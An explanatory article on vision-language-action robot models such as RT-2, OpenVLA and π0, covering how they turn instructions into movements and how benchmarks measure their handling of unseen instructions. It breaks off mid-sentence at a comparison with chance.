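# How vision-language-action robot models interpret instructions they were never trained on

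## How a vision-language-action model turns an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a sentence, such as "place water bottle upright", and outputs the robot's next movement. Engineers start with a network already trained on a very large stock of web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The name comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that used it for a model controlling a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

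Most of the interest in VLAs comes from what they learn in the web stage of training. RT-2's robot recordings cover a few hundred instructions about cans, drawers and snacks, yet the robot could put an object on a particular number or icon when told to, even though no recording included that kind of instruction. A successful trial is not enough to establish whether the robot is doing what the speaker wanted, or what goal it has learned to pursue. The answers depend largely on how the model converts an instruction into motor commands.

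### Policies and copying

Roboticists call the function that leads from a robot's images and instruction to its next action a policy. The usual notation is

π(a | o, l)

where o is the observation (camera images and, in some models, the angles of the robot's joints), l is the instruction and a is an action. The expression stands for the probability that the policy gives to action a when it has o and l as inputs. The robot draws one action from this distribution, carries it out, takes a new picture and draws again, until the policy issues a stop command or the time runs out. One such run is an episode.

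Policies of this kind learn by copying. A demonstration is an episode in which a human supplies the actions; the recording keeps each image together with the action that followed, and an annotator adds a sentence that describes the task. Behaviour cloning then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

−Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, l)

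over every time step t of every demonstration. Suppose the gripper moved slightly left at some moment, with a certain picture on camera and "pick iced tea can" as the label. Training nudges up the probability of moving slightly left, given that picture and that label. The formula has no term for the can, or for having the can in hand at the end.

In *RT-1*, the paper on RT-2's predecessor, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) define their aim through a reward that is 1 if the robot performed the instruction and 0 if it did not, averaged over instructions and starting scenes. They train the model by behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrations and never computes that reward. Success affects training only through the choice of demonstrations, since every episode in the training set is successful.

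### One step of RT-2

RT-2 starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on web images and text that answers in text. A VLM produces its answer one token at a time. Each token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position the VLM assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues wrote robot movements as text so that the VLM could produce them.

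At each control step, the model receives the current camera image and a question such as "what action should the robot take to pick up the apple?", where "pick up the apple" is the user's instruction. It answers with eight whole numbers. The first can end the episode, the next three give the gripper's displacement along three axes, another three give its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper extends. The last seven represent continuous quantities, so the researchers divide the range of each into 256 equal bins and use the bin number.

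In one example from the paper, a variant of RT-2 that writes a short plan before the numbers outputs "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127" for a robot about to pick up a can of 7up. If each range of movement is centred on zero, a value near 128 means almost no motion, so the numbers describe a small shift along one axis and a slight turn of the wrist, with no reference to the can.

Each bin number still has to be represented by a token. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs behind RT-2, already has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 143 becomes the token for 143. PaLM-E, the other VLM, lacks such tokens, so the team overwrote the 256 least frequent tokens in its vocabulary. These tokens used to represent rare pieces of text, and the model learns their new meaning as bins entirely from the robot data.

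Because the tokens come one after another, the probability of a whole action is a product:

π(a | o, l) = p(a₁ | o, l) · p(a₂ | o, l, a₁) · … · p(a₈ | o, l, a₁, …, a₇)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens, which ordinary language-model training already maximises. Behaviour cloning and next-token prediction are therefore the same calculation here. A large part of the recipe's appeal is that the researchers could reuse an existing VLM and its training method without adding any parameters.

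Without a restriction, a VLM might answer a robot prompt with ordinary text instead of an action. The software therefore lets the model sample only from valid action tokens when the prompt is a robot prompt, and from the full vocabulary when it is an ordinary question about a picture. Every instruction, sensible or not, then produces eight numbers that the robot can execute as a movement. As a result, the basic version of RT-2 cannot say that there is no apple on the table or ask which apple the person meant.

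After the arm makes its small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives it with the same question. The largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, far too many for a computer on board the robot, so it runs on a cluster of processors in the cloud and sends answers over the network one to three times per second. A version with 5 billion parameters runs at about five times per second. During a ten-second task, the larger model produces ten to thirty answers, each computed from the instruction and the latest picture.

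### Robot data and web data

RT-2's robot data build on the RT-1 collection of about 130,000 demonstrations, which 13 robots recorded over 17 months in mock office kitchens. The instructions paired with the demonstrations follow a few templates. The RT-2 paper's list of skills has eight entries, although its stated total is seven. The counts below come from the RT-1 paper by Brohan and colleagues.

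| Skill | Number of instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 337 | move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry |
| Pick an object out of a receptacle and place it on the counter | 162 | pick green jalapeno chip bag from paper bowl and place on counter |
| Pick an object | 130 | pick iced tea can |
| Place an object into a receptacle | 84 | place brown chip bag into white bowl |
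| Place an object upright | 8 | place water bottle upright |
| Knock an object over | 8 | knock redbull can over |
| Open a drawer | 3 | open the top drawer |
| Close a drawer | 3 | close the middle drawer |

Nine further instructions, including opening a jar of pistachios and pulling a napkin from a dispenser, bring RT-1's total to 744. Nearly all of the instructions consist of a verb and the names of one or more objects, and close to half use the same verb phrase with different nouns. The robot learns from this set how to grasp, carry, tip and pull, and Brohan and colleagues state that the web stage adds no new motions.

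Further training on these recordings alone could easily make the network lose some of what it had learned before. RT-2 is instead trained on robot data and web data together, a method called co-fine-tuning, which makes it less likely to lose its web knowledge. Every batch mixes demonstrations with captioned pictures and questions about pictures from the VLM's original training, and one set of weights learns from both. Within a batch, the network may have to describe a photograph in one example and produce eight numbers for a gripper in the next.

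The web data is far larger than the set of robot demonstrations. Most of it comes from WebLI, which holds about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, and a billion remain after the researchers keep only the best-matching tenth. If training examples were drawn in proportion to the size of each source, demonstrations would hardly ever appear. The researchers therefore increased the weight of the demonstrations until they formed about half of the mixture for the PaLI-X version and about two thirds for the PaLM-E version. In their tests, models co-fine-tuned on both sources generalised better than models fine-tuned on robot data alone.

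### Models after RT-2

Google DeepMind did not publish RT-2's weights. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model whose weights and training code anyone can download, and much of the later research has used it instead. The model follows RT-2's approach at a smaller scale, with 7 billion parameters. It is built on a VLM called Prismatic, which joins the language model Llama 2 to two image encoders. SigLIP is better at recognizing what things are, and DINOv2 is better at locating them exactly. The robot data are larger and far more varied than RT-2's, with 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of datasets from many kinds of robot. Each action has seven numbers instead of eight. The 256 bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the recorded movements, so that a few extreme movements do not widen every bin and make the arm less precise.

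For word meanings, the more important difference is that OpenVLA's fine-tuning uses only robot data. The network passes through the demonstrations 27 times, and the loss is computed only on its action tokens. The training data includes no captions or questions about images to refresh what the model learned from the web, so the finished policy has only the web knowledge that remains after fine-tuning. OpenVLA can run without the cloud, at about 6 steps per second on one consumer graphics card.

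Six steps per second is slow for folding a shirt. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, adds an action expert to the VLM, a separate part of the network that turns the VLM's internal states into continuous movements. The VLM has 3 billion parameters and processes the images and the instruction. The action expert has 300 million parameters of its own and processes the joint angles and actions. Its only information about the instruction comes from the VLM's internal states. It outputs a chunk of 50 future actions at once, without dividing them into bins or writing them as text tokens, which lets the robot move at up to 50 commands per second.

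The expert produces a chunk by a method called flow matching. In training, the software blends a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε,

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

for some τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the direction that leads from the blend towards the demonstrated chunk. At run time there is no demonstration to blend in. The expert begins with pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps along the direction v that it has learned to predict,

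A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v(A^τ, o, l)

after which the noise has become a smooth piece of movement. The observation and the instruction enter at every one of the ten steps. If the demonstrations contain two good ways to grasp a cup, different noise can lead to different grasps, where a policy that merely predicted the average movement might close the gripper somewhere between the two.

Despite the difference in engineering, the model still learns by copying recorded actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer π0.7 model's training objective as the log-probability of the recorded actions given the observations and prompt. This is the behaviour-cloning formula with a chunk of actions in place of a single action, and flow matching optimises it only approximately. The action expert has grown to 860 million parameters, alongside a 4-billion-parameter VLM. The expert's training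 signal is blocked from flowing back into the VLM, which instead learns from action tokens, as RT-2 did. The training mixture also includes web data.

### Two older arrangements

RT-1 belongs to an earlier family of models. It used a ready-made text network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the whole instruction into one fixed list of numbers. That list rescaled and shifted the features that an image network extracted from the last six camera frames. A small Transformer (the type of network that also underlies language models) then converted the result into binned actions three times per second. The whole policy had 35 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest RT-2. The image network had prior training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but it was trained separately from the text network, and no part of RT-1 had prior training on pictures paired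 with sentences. RT-1 therefore had to learn which words go with which sights from the kitchen demonstrations.

The other arrangement kept language and movement separate. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model plans using 551 separate skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction like "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the language model scores how probable each description is as the next step. A second network, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed right now. It learned from episodes that counted as successes only if two of three human raters agreed. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge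 is in view, so the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds the chosen step to the text and scores the skills again, repeating until the language model's best next step is "done".

SayCan therefore has two things that RT-2 in its basic form lacks: a plan that a person can read, and an explicit estimate of whether the next step is feasible. However, only SayCan's planner benefits from web knowledge. The separate controllers that carry out the steps do not, which is why the RT-2 team trained a single network that outputs the actions itself. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) counts SayCan as a VLA because it defines a VLA as any model that generates actions from vision and language and is built on at least one large pretrained model. More commonly, the term refers only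 to a VLM that has been further trained to output robot actions. The puzzle about new instructions arises mainly for models of this kind, because they have no written step between the instruction and the movement.

### Where the goal enters

In RT-2, OpenVLA and π0, the instruction l is the only input that specifies a goal. The policy receives no image of the finished state, no reward and no list of conditions the outcome must meet. Behaviour cloning uses a loss that compares the policy's actions with a demonstrator's, but only during training. RT-2's stop command, which is meant to signal success, is also a predicted token. The policy outputs it in scenes that resemble those in which demonstrations ended, and no other component confirms that the task is complete.

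A prompt for π0.7, a newer model, can include the overall task, the current subtask, an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and settings for speed and quality, including a flag that reads "Mistake: false". The image specifies details that a short sentence leaves open, such as how to grasp a fridge handle. At run time, a second network generates it from the camera view and the same subtask text, so a misinterpretation of the text can carry over into the image. The flag prompts the policy to act as in recordings that annotators marked as free of mistakes, but it doesn't detect mistakes. If the arm carries the wrong cup to the sink, smoothly and at the requested speed, the policy has no stored goal to check the result against.

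## What makes an instruction new to the robot

An instruction is new to a robot if it does not appear in the robot data that its policy learned from. For RT-2, "pick coke can" is an old instruction and "move coke can to taylor swift" is a new one, although the web data used to train its VLM very likely included both the can and the singer. The same instruction can be new to one robot and familiar to another if their policies learned from different robot data.

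A new instruction is also different from a new situation. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which revises a widely used simulated benchmark called LIBERO, describes a task as a triple

T = (l, e, G)

where l is again the instruction and e is the environment: the background and lighting, the objects present and their starting positions. The success rule G(s, l) is 1 if state s fulfils the instruction and 0 otherwise, much like RT-1's reward. When Brohan and colleagues told RT-2 to pick up a Coke can on an office desk, they changed e and kept l. Someone who rewords l as l′ changes the sentence, but G(s, l′) = G(s, l) for every state s. If no trained instruction has the same success states, the task is new as well as the sentence.

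### Kinds of novelty

New instructions differ in what is missing from the robot data. Most of the examples below come from tests by Brohan and colleagues. The grapes example is from *OpenVLA*, and the speckled book example is from *LIBERO-X*, another simulated benchmark, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

| What is new | Instruction | What the robot data lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | navy speckle book caddy's back | This clipped form of "Place the navy speckle book into the caddy's back compartment" |
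| Object name | pick octopus toy | Any octopus toy |
| Pairing of object and action | take purple grapes out of pot | This combination |
| Relation | move apple to cup with same color | Instructions that compare one object with another |
| Concept | move coke can near X | Letters as destinations |
| Motion | point at coke can | Pointing |
| Manner | push coke can into sink | Pushing an object to a place instead of carrying it there |

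Many sentences fit more than one row. An octopus toy has both an unfamiliar name and an unfamiliar shape to grip. In *OpenVLA*'s "put carrot on plate", the instruction was in the training data, but the test carrot is longer and wider than the one in the demonstrations. RT-2's robot data has no pointing skill, but the arm may approach the can much as it does before a grasp, and then only the place where it stops is new. For manner, the same test set also has "put" and "drop coke can into sink", and a rule G based only on the final state cannot distinguish the three.

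### What the papers' labels contain

*OpenVLA* defines semantic generalization as coping with "unseen target objects, instructions, and concepts from the Internet", which spans several rows of the table. It applies this label to four tasks on the WidowX, a small tabletop arm. The robot has to move a wind-up skull toy into a drying rack, lift a roll of white tape, take purple grapes out of a pot, and stack a blue cup on a pink one. The skull and the tape are unseen objects. The grapes and the cups are ordinary objects, but the researchers count the instructions as unseen. None of the four tasks requires an abstract concept or a fact about the world.

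The tape could equally be classified under physical generalization. Most policies struggle with its ring shape and drive the gripper into the hole, so a failure with the tape may have nothing to do with language. An AAA battery is also absent from the demonstrations in that setting, but the researchers classify it under physical generalization because it is small and thin.

Brohan and colleagues test what they call emergent capabilities with 38 instructions that depend much more on outside knowledge. They group these into symbol understanding, reasoning and human recognition. To follow "move coke can near X", the robot has to recognise a letter, and to follow "move cup to a search engine", it has to connect a logo with what the company does. The robot data contains neither piece of knowledge.

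The reasoning group tests several different skills. "Move banana near the sum of two plus one" requires arithmetic, but "move banana to 2", in the same subgroup, only requires reading a numeral. So does "move coke can near 3", which is in the symbol group. The reasoning group also includes "Bewegen Sie den Apfel in die rote Tasse", German for "move the apple into the red cup". A model could therefore raise its reasoning average by handling translations and colours while getting the sums wrong.

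Later papers categorize new instructions and test conditions differently. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) sorts its tests by language complexity, object diversity and visual variation. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, keep the tabletop the same and change the object category, the target location, the spatial description or the action in the instruction. Because the tabletop stays the same, any change in the robot's success must come from the instruction. According to *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of datasets and benchmarks, many test suites vary task complexity and scene variety together, which makes failures hard to attribute.

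### Where the definition is hard to apply

*OpenVLA* counts "place apple on plate" as new for the mobile robot that Google used for RT-2, because that robot's demonstrations only cover moving the apple near the plate. All the nouns are familiar, and the arm's path need not change much. But an apple beside the plate satisfies the old instruction but not the new one, so the task is new under rule G. The relation "on" is less clearly new, because the same robot's demonstrations include placing things into bowls, and OpenVLA also trained on recordings of a WidowX putting a carrot on a plate. The model could plausibly generalize from those cases to the apple without drawing on web data.

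Whether an instruction is new also depends on which recordings are checked. OpenVLA's training mixture draws on 27 datasets. Recordings from the Bridge project, which include the WidowX collection BridgeData V2, make up about 13 percent of the mixture. The paper calls the skull toy unseen because it does not appear in BridgeData V2. It calls the cup-stacking instruction unseen only because BridgeData V2 has no such demonstration in one particular sink. Neither statement rules out a toy skull or a stack of cups in the other datasets.

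The paper lists a Pepsi can as an unseen object for the Google robot, but the RT-1 collection, on which OpenVLA trained, includes the instruction "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". The can was therefore not new to OpenVLA, unless the released version of that collection leaves it out.

Concepts that are common on the web but missing from the robot data, such as Taylor Swift, count as new under the definition. Researchers choose them deliberately because a robot that acts correctly on an instruction containing one probably learned its meaning from web training. The web and robot data sometimes overlap, though. PaLM-E, one of the VLMs behind RT-2, had already trained on robot images paired with questions about planning. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these images can resemble the scenes in their generalization tests, but say that none included the low-level actions being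 tested.

Outsiders can inspect little of the web data behind OpenVLA. The developers of its language model and two image encoders published the weights but not the training data. Only the data from the final stage of the VLM's training, about a million examples from open datasets, is available. Outsiders can search the robot recordings for a skull toy, but they cannot establish whether the image encoders were trained on pictures of wind-up skulls, or on how many. This gap hardly matters for someone as famous as Taylor Swift, but for less famous things, the claim that a concept came from the web is inferred from how common the concept is.

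### How benchmarks grade the distance from training

A yes-or-no definition treats a synonym and an unheard-of task alike, so several recent benchmarks sort their tests into levels by how much they differ from training. Wang and colleagues use five levels, each of which keeps the changes from the levels below it. Their training set has 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes. Level 1 moves the objects slightly from their training positions, and Level 2 moves them further. Level 3 adds irrelevant objects and rearranges the scene, for instance by swapping the target with a distractor. The instruction, such as "Place the green bowl in the right of the bowl drainer", stays the same through Level 3.

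Level 4 varies colour, texture and size, adds lookalikes and allows targets from unseen categories, so the bowl in the example gives way to tomato sauce. Only Level 5 rewords the sentence while keeping its meaning. It has five variants:

- L5-1 replaces words with synonyms.
- L5-2 compresses the sentence, as with the speckled book.
- L5-3 changes the word order.
- L5-4 switches between active and passive voice.
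- L5-5 adds redundant description.

A robot may fail at Level 5 because of the wording, the tomato sauce or the rearranged table, so the drop from Level 4 to Level 5 is a better measure of sensitivity to wording than the Level 5 score alone.

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of a task separately from its difficulty. Its 170 tasks form 11 suites under the headings Safety, Distractor, Extrapolation and Long Horizon, and each suite has three difficulty levels, L0 to L2. Models train only on L0, so L0 tasks stay within the training distribution, and L2 tasks are the hardest. Testers can change the language of any task in grades W0 to W4 and its appearance in grades V0 to V4, so they can reword a familiar task without changing anything else.

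The L levels do not always measure how far an instruction is from the training data. *LoopVLA* (2026) describes the Extrapolation heading as covering new compositions of tasks and the Distractor heading as covering variation in the surroundings. It trains and tests its own model only on L0, so its VLA-Arena score does not measure performance beyond the training level. *StellaVLA* (2026) tests at L1 and L2 on tasks absent from the training data, but at test time it gives its policy one structured demonstration of the target task in addition to the instruction. Even within one suite, a higher level is not reliably harder. With the demonstration, StellaVLA did better at L2 than at L0 in the Task Workflows suite.

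The six tracks of *VLABench*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, are closer to a list of kinds than to a ladder.

| Track | How the test differs from training | What is new in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar objects, minimal differences | Little or nothing |
| 2 | Targets from unseen object categories | Object name |
| 3 | A clue that takes common sense replaces the target's name | Concept |
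| 4 | More complex, unseen instructions for the tasks of Track 1 | Wording |
| 5 | Different tasks that need similar actions | Task |
| 6 | Long composite tasks, in training as well as in the test | Depends on the task |

Track 3 of VLABench tests knowledge with instructions such as "Insert the national flower of the Netherlands into the vase," which requires the robot to work out that the flower is a tulip and then find one. Another VLABench instruction begins "Ah, I just spent an hour working out at the gym" and turns out to be an indirect request for a cold soda from the fridge. This wording is new in a stronger sense than a synonym would be, because the speaker never names the action. The benchmark also computes a separate difficulty level from the number of task variants, sub-steps and reasoning steps.

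### Concepts and motions

Track 5 changes the task but keeps the actions similar, and most of the other tests in this section also don't require new movements. Brohan and colleagues give a reason in their RT-2 paper. They expected nouns, relations and other concepts to transfer from web data even if the robot data lacked them, but they did not expect new motions to transfer. A captioned photograph can link a word to what an object looks like, but the captions and questions in RT-2's web data do not include gripper displacements.

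RT-2's reported failures fit this expectation. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding a towel and grasping an object by a specific part such as its handle. A smaller version, trained to push blocks around a table, is an even clearer case. Given instructions about a pen and a banana, it moved to the correct object but could not control it. The pen rolled off the table, and the banana was hard to steer because the arm touched it far from its centre of mass.

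The researchers conclude that concepts transfer in RT-2 but new motions do not, and their evidence is more systematic for concepts. To test concepts, they ran each of 38 instructions five times, nearly all of which call for picking something up or moving it to a marked place. For motions, they list failures they noticed but give no success rate. Three pointing instructions come closest to a measurement, but the paper reports their results only as part of an average for unfamiliar environments. The researchers suspect that their robot data covers too narrow a range of skills, and they suggest that videos of humans could be a source of new ones.

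## What robots did when given new instructions

In July 2023 a reporter for The New York Times watched an RT-2 robot at a table with a toy lion, a toy whale and a toy dinosaur on it. When told to "pick up the extinct animal", the robot picked up the dinosaur. To choose it based on the meaning of the words, the policy would have to recognise the toy as a dinosaur and connect dinosaurs with extinction, and the kitchen demonstrations contain nothing about extinction. But this was a single grasp, and a robot choosing at random would pick the dinosaur one time in three. The policy could also have favoured that toy for another reason, such as its shape or position.

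The same reporter also saw the robot get the flavours of sodas wrong and once identify a fruit as "white". Both are recognition errors, and a robot told to fetch a particular flavour would need to recognise it.

*RT-2: New model translates vision and language into action* (Chebotar and Yu, 2023), Google DeepMind's announcement of the model, pictures the robot arm lifting a toy dinosaur from a table full of toys, food and other objects, and shows 15 further examples. In one, the robot was told to move a banana to Germany. In another, it was told to pick up "the bag about to fall off the table", which meant choosing the more precariously placed of two bags. A small version of RT-2 that pushes objects around a tabletop pushed a ketchup bottle to a blue cube with two other sauces nearby. Of these objects, only the cube was in its training data. The variant that writes a plan before it acts chose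 a rock as an improvised hammer.

These demonstrations show the range of things RT-2 could do at least once, but not how often it succeeded. Neither the extinct-animal instruction nor the Germany one is among the 38 in RT-2's measured test.

### RT-2's measured test

The researchers first explored what the PaLI-X version of RT-2 could do. They looked for tasks that combine web knowledge with the robot's experience, and sorted them into three groups covering symbols, reasoning and people. The test is therefore not a random sample of what a person might ask for, and it may slightly favour the PaLI-X version.

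The test compared four models: the two versions of RT-2, RT-1, and a model built on VC-1. VC-1 is an image network with extensive visual pretraining, and the researchers added a separate text encoder to it. All four models learned from the same robot data. Each attempted every instruction five times, for a total of 190 trials per model. The models took turns under the same conditions, so that a change in the light or the layout would affect all of them. The success rates below come from Brohan and colleagues.

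| What the instruction requires | Example | Trials | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numerals | move coke can near Y | 15 | 7% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| Pictures, first set | move apple to duck | 20 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Pictures, second set | push coke can on top of heart | 15 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 93% |
| Numbers and sums | move banana near the answer of three times two | 20 | 0% | 5% | 35% | 25% |
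| Logos | move cup to android | 25 | 8% | 0% | 56% | 52% |
| Nutrition | pick a healthy drink | 25 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Colours and languages | move apple to vaso verde | 40 | 13% | 28% | 35% | 58% |
| Celebrities | move coke can to tom cruise | 15 | 20% | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| People by appearance | move coke can to person with glasses | 15 | 7% | 20% | 53% | 53% |
| Overall | | 190 | 11% | 17% | 40% | 60% |

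The PaLI-X version averaged 82 percent on symbols, 46 percent on reasoning and 53 percent on people. The overall figure of 60 percent averages those three numbers, so the 30 trials with people count as much as the 110 with reasoning. Across all 190 trials, the model succeeded 109 times, or 57 percent, and RT-1 succeeded 34 times. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. RT-1 had no pretraining on pictures paired with sentences, so the gap is good evidence that such pretraining helps a robot with instructions of this kind.

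The results for single rows are much less reliable. The PaLI-X version did worst on numbers and sums, succeeding in 5 of 20 trials. One of the four instructions in that row, "move banana to 2", involves no arithmetic and was run five times. The researchers don't break the row down further, so all five successes could have come from that instruction. They do list "extended reasoning requiring multiple layers of indirection" among the things RT-2 did poorly.

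The PaLM-E version did better on this row, which the researchers attribute to a pretraining mixture that made PaLM-E more capable at calculation. That is plausible, but a lead of 7 successes to 5 is too small to need an explanation. The much larger gap on the second set of pictures shows that web pretraining does not bring the same abilities to every VLA. Both versions learned from the same demonstrations, yet one succeeded in 14 of 15 trials and the other in 3. On the first set, the PaLM-E version did no better than RT-1.

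RT-1 did fairly well on nutrition, which may be partly because cans and snacks are common in its training data. A policy that can pick up drinks but can't distinguish healthy ones will still sometimes pick up the right one.

### Choosing correctly and finishing the task

A success rate combines two abilities. For an instruction with one correct target,

P(success) = P(right target) × P(task completed | right target)

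The PaLI-X version succeeded 91 percent of the time on instructions from its training data and 53 percent of the time on instructions involving photographs of celebrities. If it moved equally well in both tests, it chose the right photograph in about 59 percent of the celebrity trials. Unfamiliar surroundings probably made its movements worse, so the share of right choices was probably higher.

Later researchers often separate the two abilities by reporting a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object the instruction refers to, whether or not the robot finishes the task. This works well for "pick a healthy drink" but would be misleading for "move coke can to tom cruise". The robot has to grasp the can whichever celebrity the speaker names, and it needs web knowledge only to choose the destination.

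### Unfamiliar objects and places

The researchers also ran a broader test with over 280 tasks, mostly picking and placing. Many of the instructions are new only because they name an object missing from the robot data, such as an egg separator, a wrist watch or a catnip toy. Other tasks keep familiar instructions but change the tabletop or the room. The comparison included MOO, a system in which a VLM marks the object of interest in the image with a single coloured pixel and a separate policy controls the robot.

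| Test | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training data | 92% | 75% | 93% | 91% |
| New objects, easy | 31% | 58% | 84% | 70% |
| New objects, hard | 43% | 48% | 76% | 62% |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71% | 38% | 75% | 96% |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9% | 41% | 71% | 48% |
| New rooms, easy | 26% | 19% | 36% | 63% |
| New rooms, hard | 14% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
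| Average of the six new conditions | 32% | 35% | 62% | 62% |

RT-1 did as well as RT-2 on the instructions both had learned, so RT-2's advantage on new ones doesn't come from better motor skills in general. Not all of the advantage comes from language either, because the rows for backgrounds and rooms include many old instructions such as "pick coke can", where the hard part is finding a familiar can in front of an unfamiliar pattern.

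The labels "easy" and "hard" refer to how unusual an object is and how difficult it is to grasp, which may explain why RT-1 scored higher on the hard objects. In all 21 hard instructions, the robot only has to pick something up. Six of the ten easy ones have the form "move pear near coconut water", so the robot has to find two objects and bring them together.

In this test, Brohan and colleagues ran each instruction between one and five times. They do not state how many other objects were within reach. That number affects what the score means, because a robot with only an egg separator within reach can succeed without knowing the word.

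### OpenVLA and the models it was compared with

*OpenVLA* describes its test scenes in more detail. It reports tests of four models on two robots, always from the same set of starting positions. Two of the models, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, are VLAs. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter RT-2 model that also trained on data from many kinds of robot. The other two, RT-1-X and Octo, are far smaller policies that aren't built on a VLM, with 35 million and 93 million parameters. The OpenVLA team ran all the trials, including those of RT-2-X, which Google DeepMind gave them access to.

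The researchers ran each task ten times on the WidowX arm. The table gives the points for the four tasks they classify as semantic generalization, and for three in which they changed the instruction but kept the starting scene the same.

| Task | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move skull into drying rack | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lift white tape | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take purple grapes out of pot | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
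| Stack blue cup on pink cup | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| **Semantic tasks, out of 40** | **10.5** | **0** | **15.5** | **14.5** |
| Put eggplant or red bottle into pot | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Lift cheese or red chili pepper | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Put blue cup or pink cup on plate | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| **Paired instructions, out of 30** | **9** | **12** | **25.5** | **27** |

In the paired tasks, the robot earned half a point if it moved towards the correct object but didn't finish the task. In the stacking task, it earned half a point if it grasped the blue cup and touched the pink one with it.

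*OpenVLA* presents RT-2-X as the stronger model on semantic tasks and attributes its lead to larger web data and co-fine-tuning. That explanation may be right, but these totals are weak support for it, as the two models are one point apart in 40 trials. The comparison with the other 13 tasks on the same arm is clearer. OpenVLA did better overall, earning 81 percent of the available points on those 13 tasks to RT-2-X's 54 percent, but it had no advantage on the semantic tasks, where it earned 36 percent to RT-2-X's 39 percent.

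RT-1-X showed a different pattern, earning 26 percent of the points on the semantic tasks and 16 percent on the rest. It also beat both VLAs on the grapes task. RT-1-X has no VLM, so it would be unlikely to get these results if the semantic tasks depended mainly on web knowledge. Scores on the four tasks reflect some mixture of word knowledge, grasping and luck, and ten trials per task are too few to separate them.

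The paired instructions are a much better test of whether the words affect what the robot does. In "Put eggplant or red bottle into pot", both objects were in the sink. From each of five starting positions, the researchers asked for the eggplant in one episode and the bottle in the next. A policy that ignores the instruction and always takes the same object can score at most 5 of the 10 points. OpenVLA and RT-2-X scored above 5 in every pair. RT-1-X never did, and Octo did only in the pair with cups, by half a point.

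Even a robot that made a new random choice in each trial would almost never score this well. Each trial is worth at most one point, so RT-2-X's total of 25.5 means it went for the correct object in at least 26 of 30 trials. The probability of doing that by coin toss is about 3 in 100,000. For OpenVLA, which scored 27, the probability is about 4 in a million.

The gripper's starting position made these tests harder than the training. In all the BridgeData V2 demonstrations from this sink, the gripper starts directly above the object it will handle, so a model can identify the target from the picture alone. In 16 of the 17 test tasks, the researchers started the gripper from a fixed point above the sink, so the robot had to choose an object and reach across for it. This is one reason RT-1-X and Octo did worse here than in earlier publications.

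### How many objects the robot could choose from

On the Google robot, OpenVLA and RT-2-X each succeeded in 29 of 35 trials under new conditions, compared with 12 for RT-1-X and 5 for Octo. RT-2-X did slightly worse on the familiar tasks, with 18 of 25. The seven new tasks tested understanding of the instruction to very different degrees, though, because the number of objects in front of the robot varied.

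- For "pick pepsi can", the can was the only object on the platform. The new elements were the can itself, at least according to the researchers' list, and a patterned tablecloth.
- Three tasks had two objects each: an orange and a bag of chips, an apple and a plate, and a banana and a pan. In the last two, there is an obvious thing to pick up and an obvious place to put it.
- Three tasks had at least three candidates. The robot had to find a banana next to an apple and a Coke can, a green cup next to a banana and a Pepsi can, or Taylor Swift among photos of three celebrities.

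RT-1-X and the two VLAs each succeeded in all five trials of the banana task, so it doesn't distinguish between models with and without web training. The green cup task does, because OpenVLA and RT-2-X picked up the cup in all five trials, while RT-1-X did so once and Octo never did. Choosing at random among three objects would give five correct picks out of five about 0.4 percent of the time.

The Taylor Swift task requires the most outside knowledge, and it produced the weakest results of the three tasks with at least three candidates. RT-2-X succeeded three times, OpenVLA and RT-1-X succeeded twice each, and Octo never did.

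The number of objects also mattered in an earlier experiment by the OpenVLA team. While choosing a VLM to build on, they fine-tuned two candidates, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1. The resulting policies performed about equally well in scenes with one object. In five tasks where the robot had to handle the named object among several, the policy based on LLaVA scored 35 percentage points higher.

### Comparing the scores with chance

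The simplest standard of comparison is a robot that moves perfectly and understands nothing. If a scene has n candidates, it picks the right one with probability p = 1/n. The probability that it succeeds at least k times in N trials is

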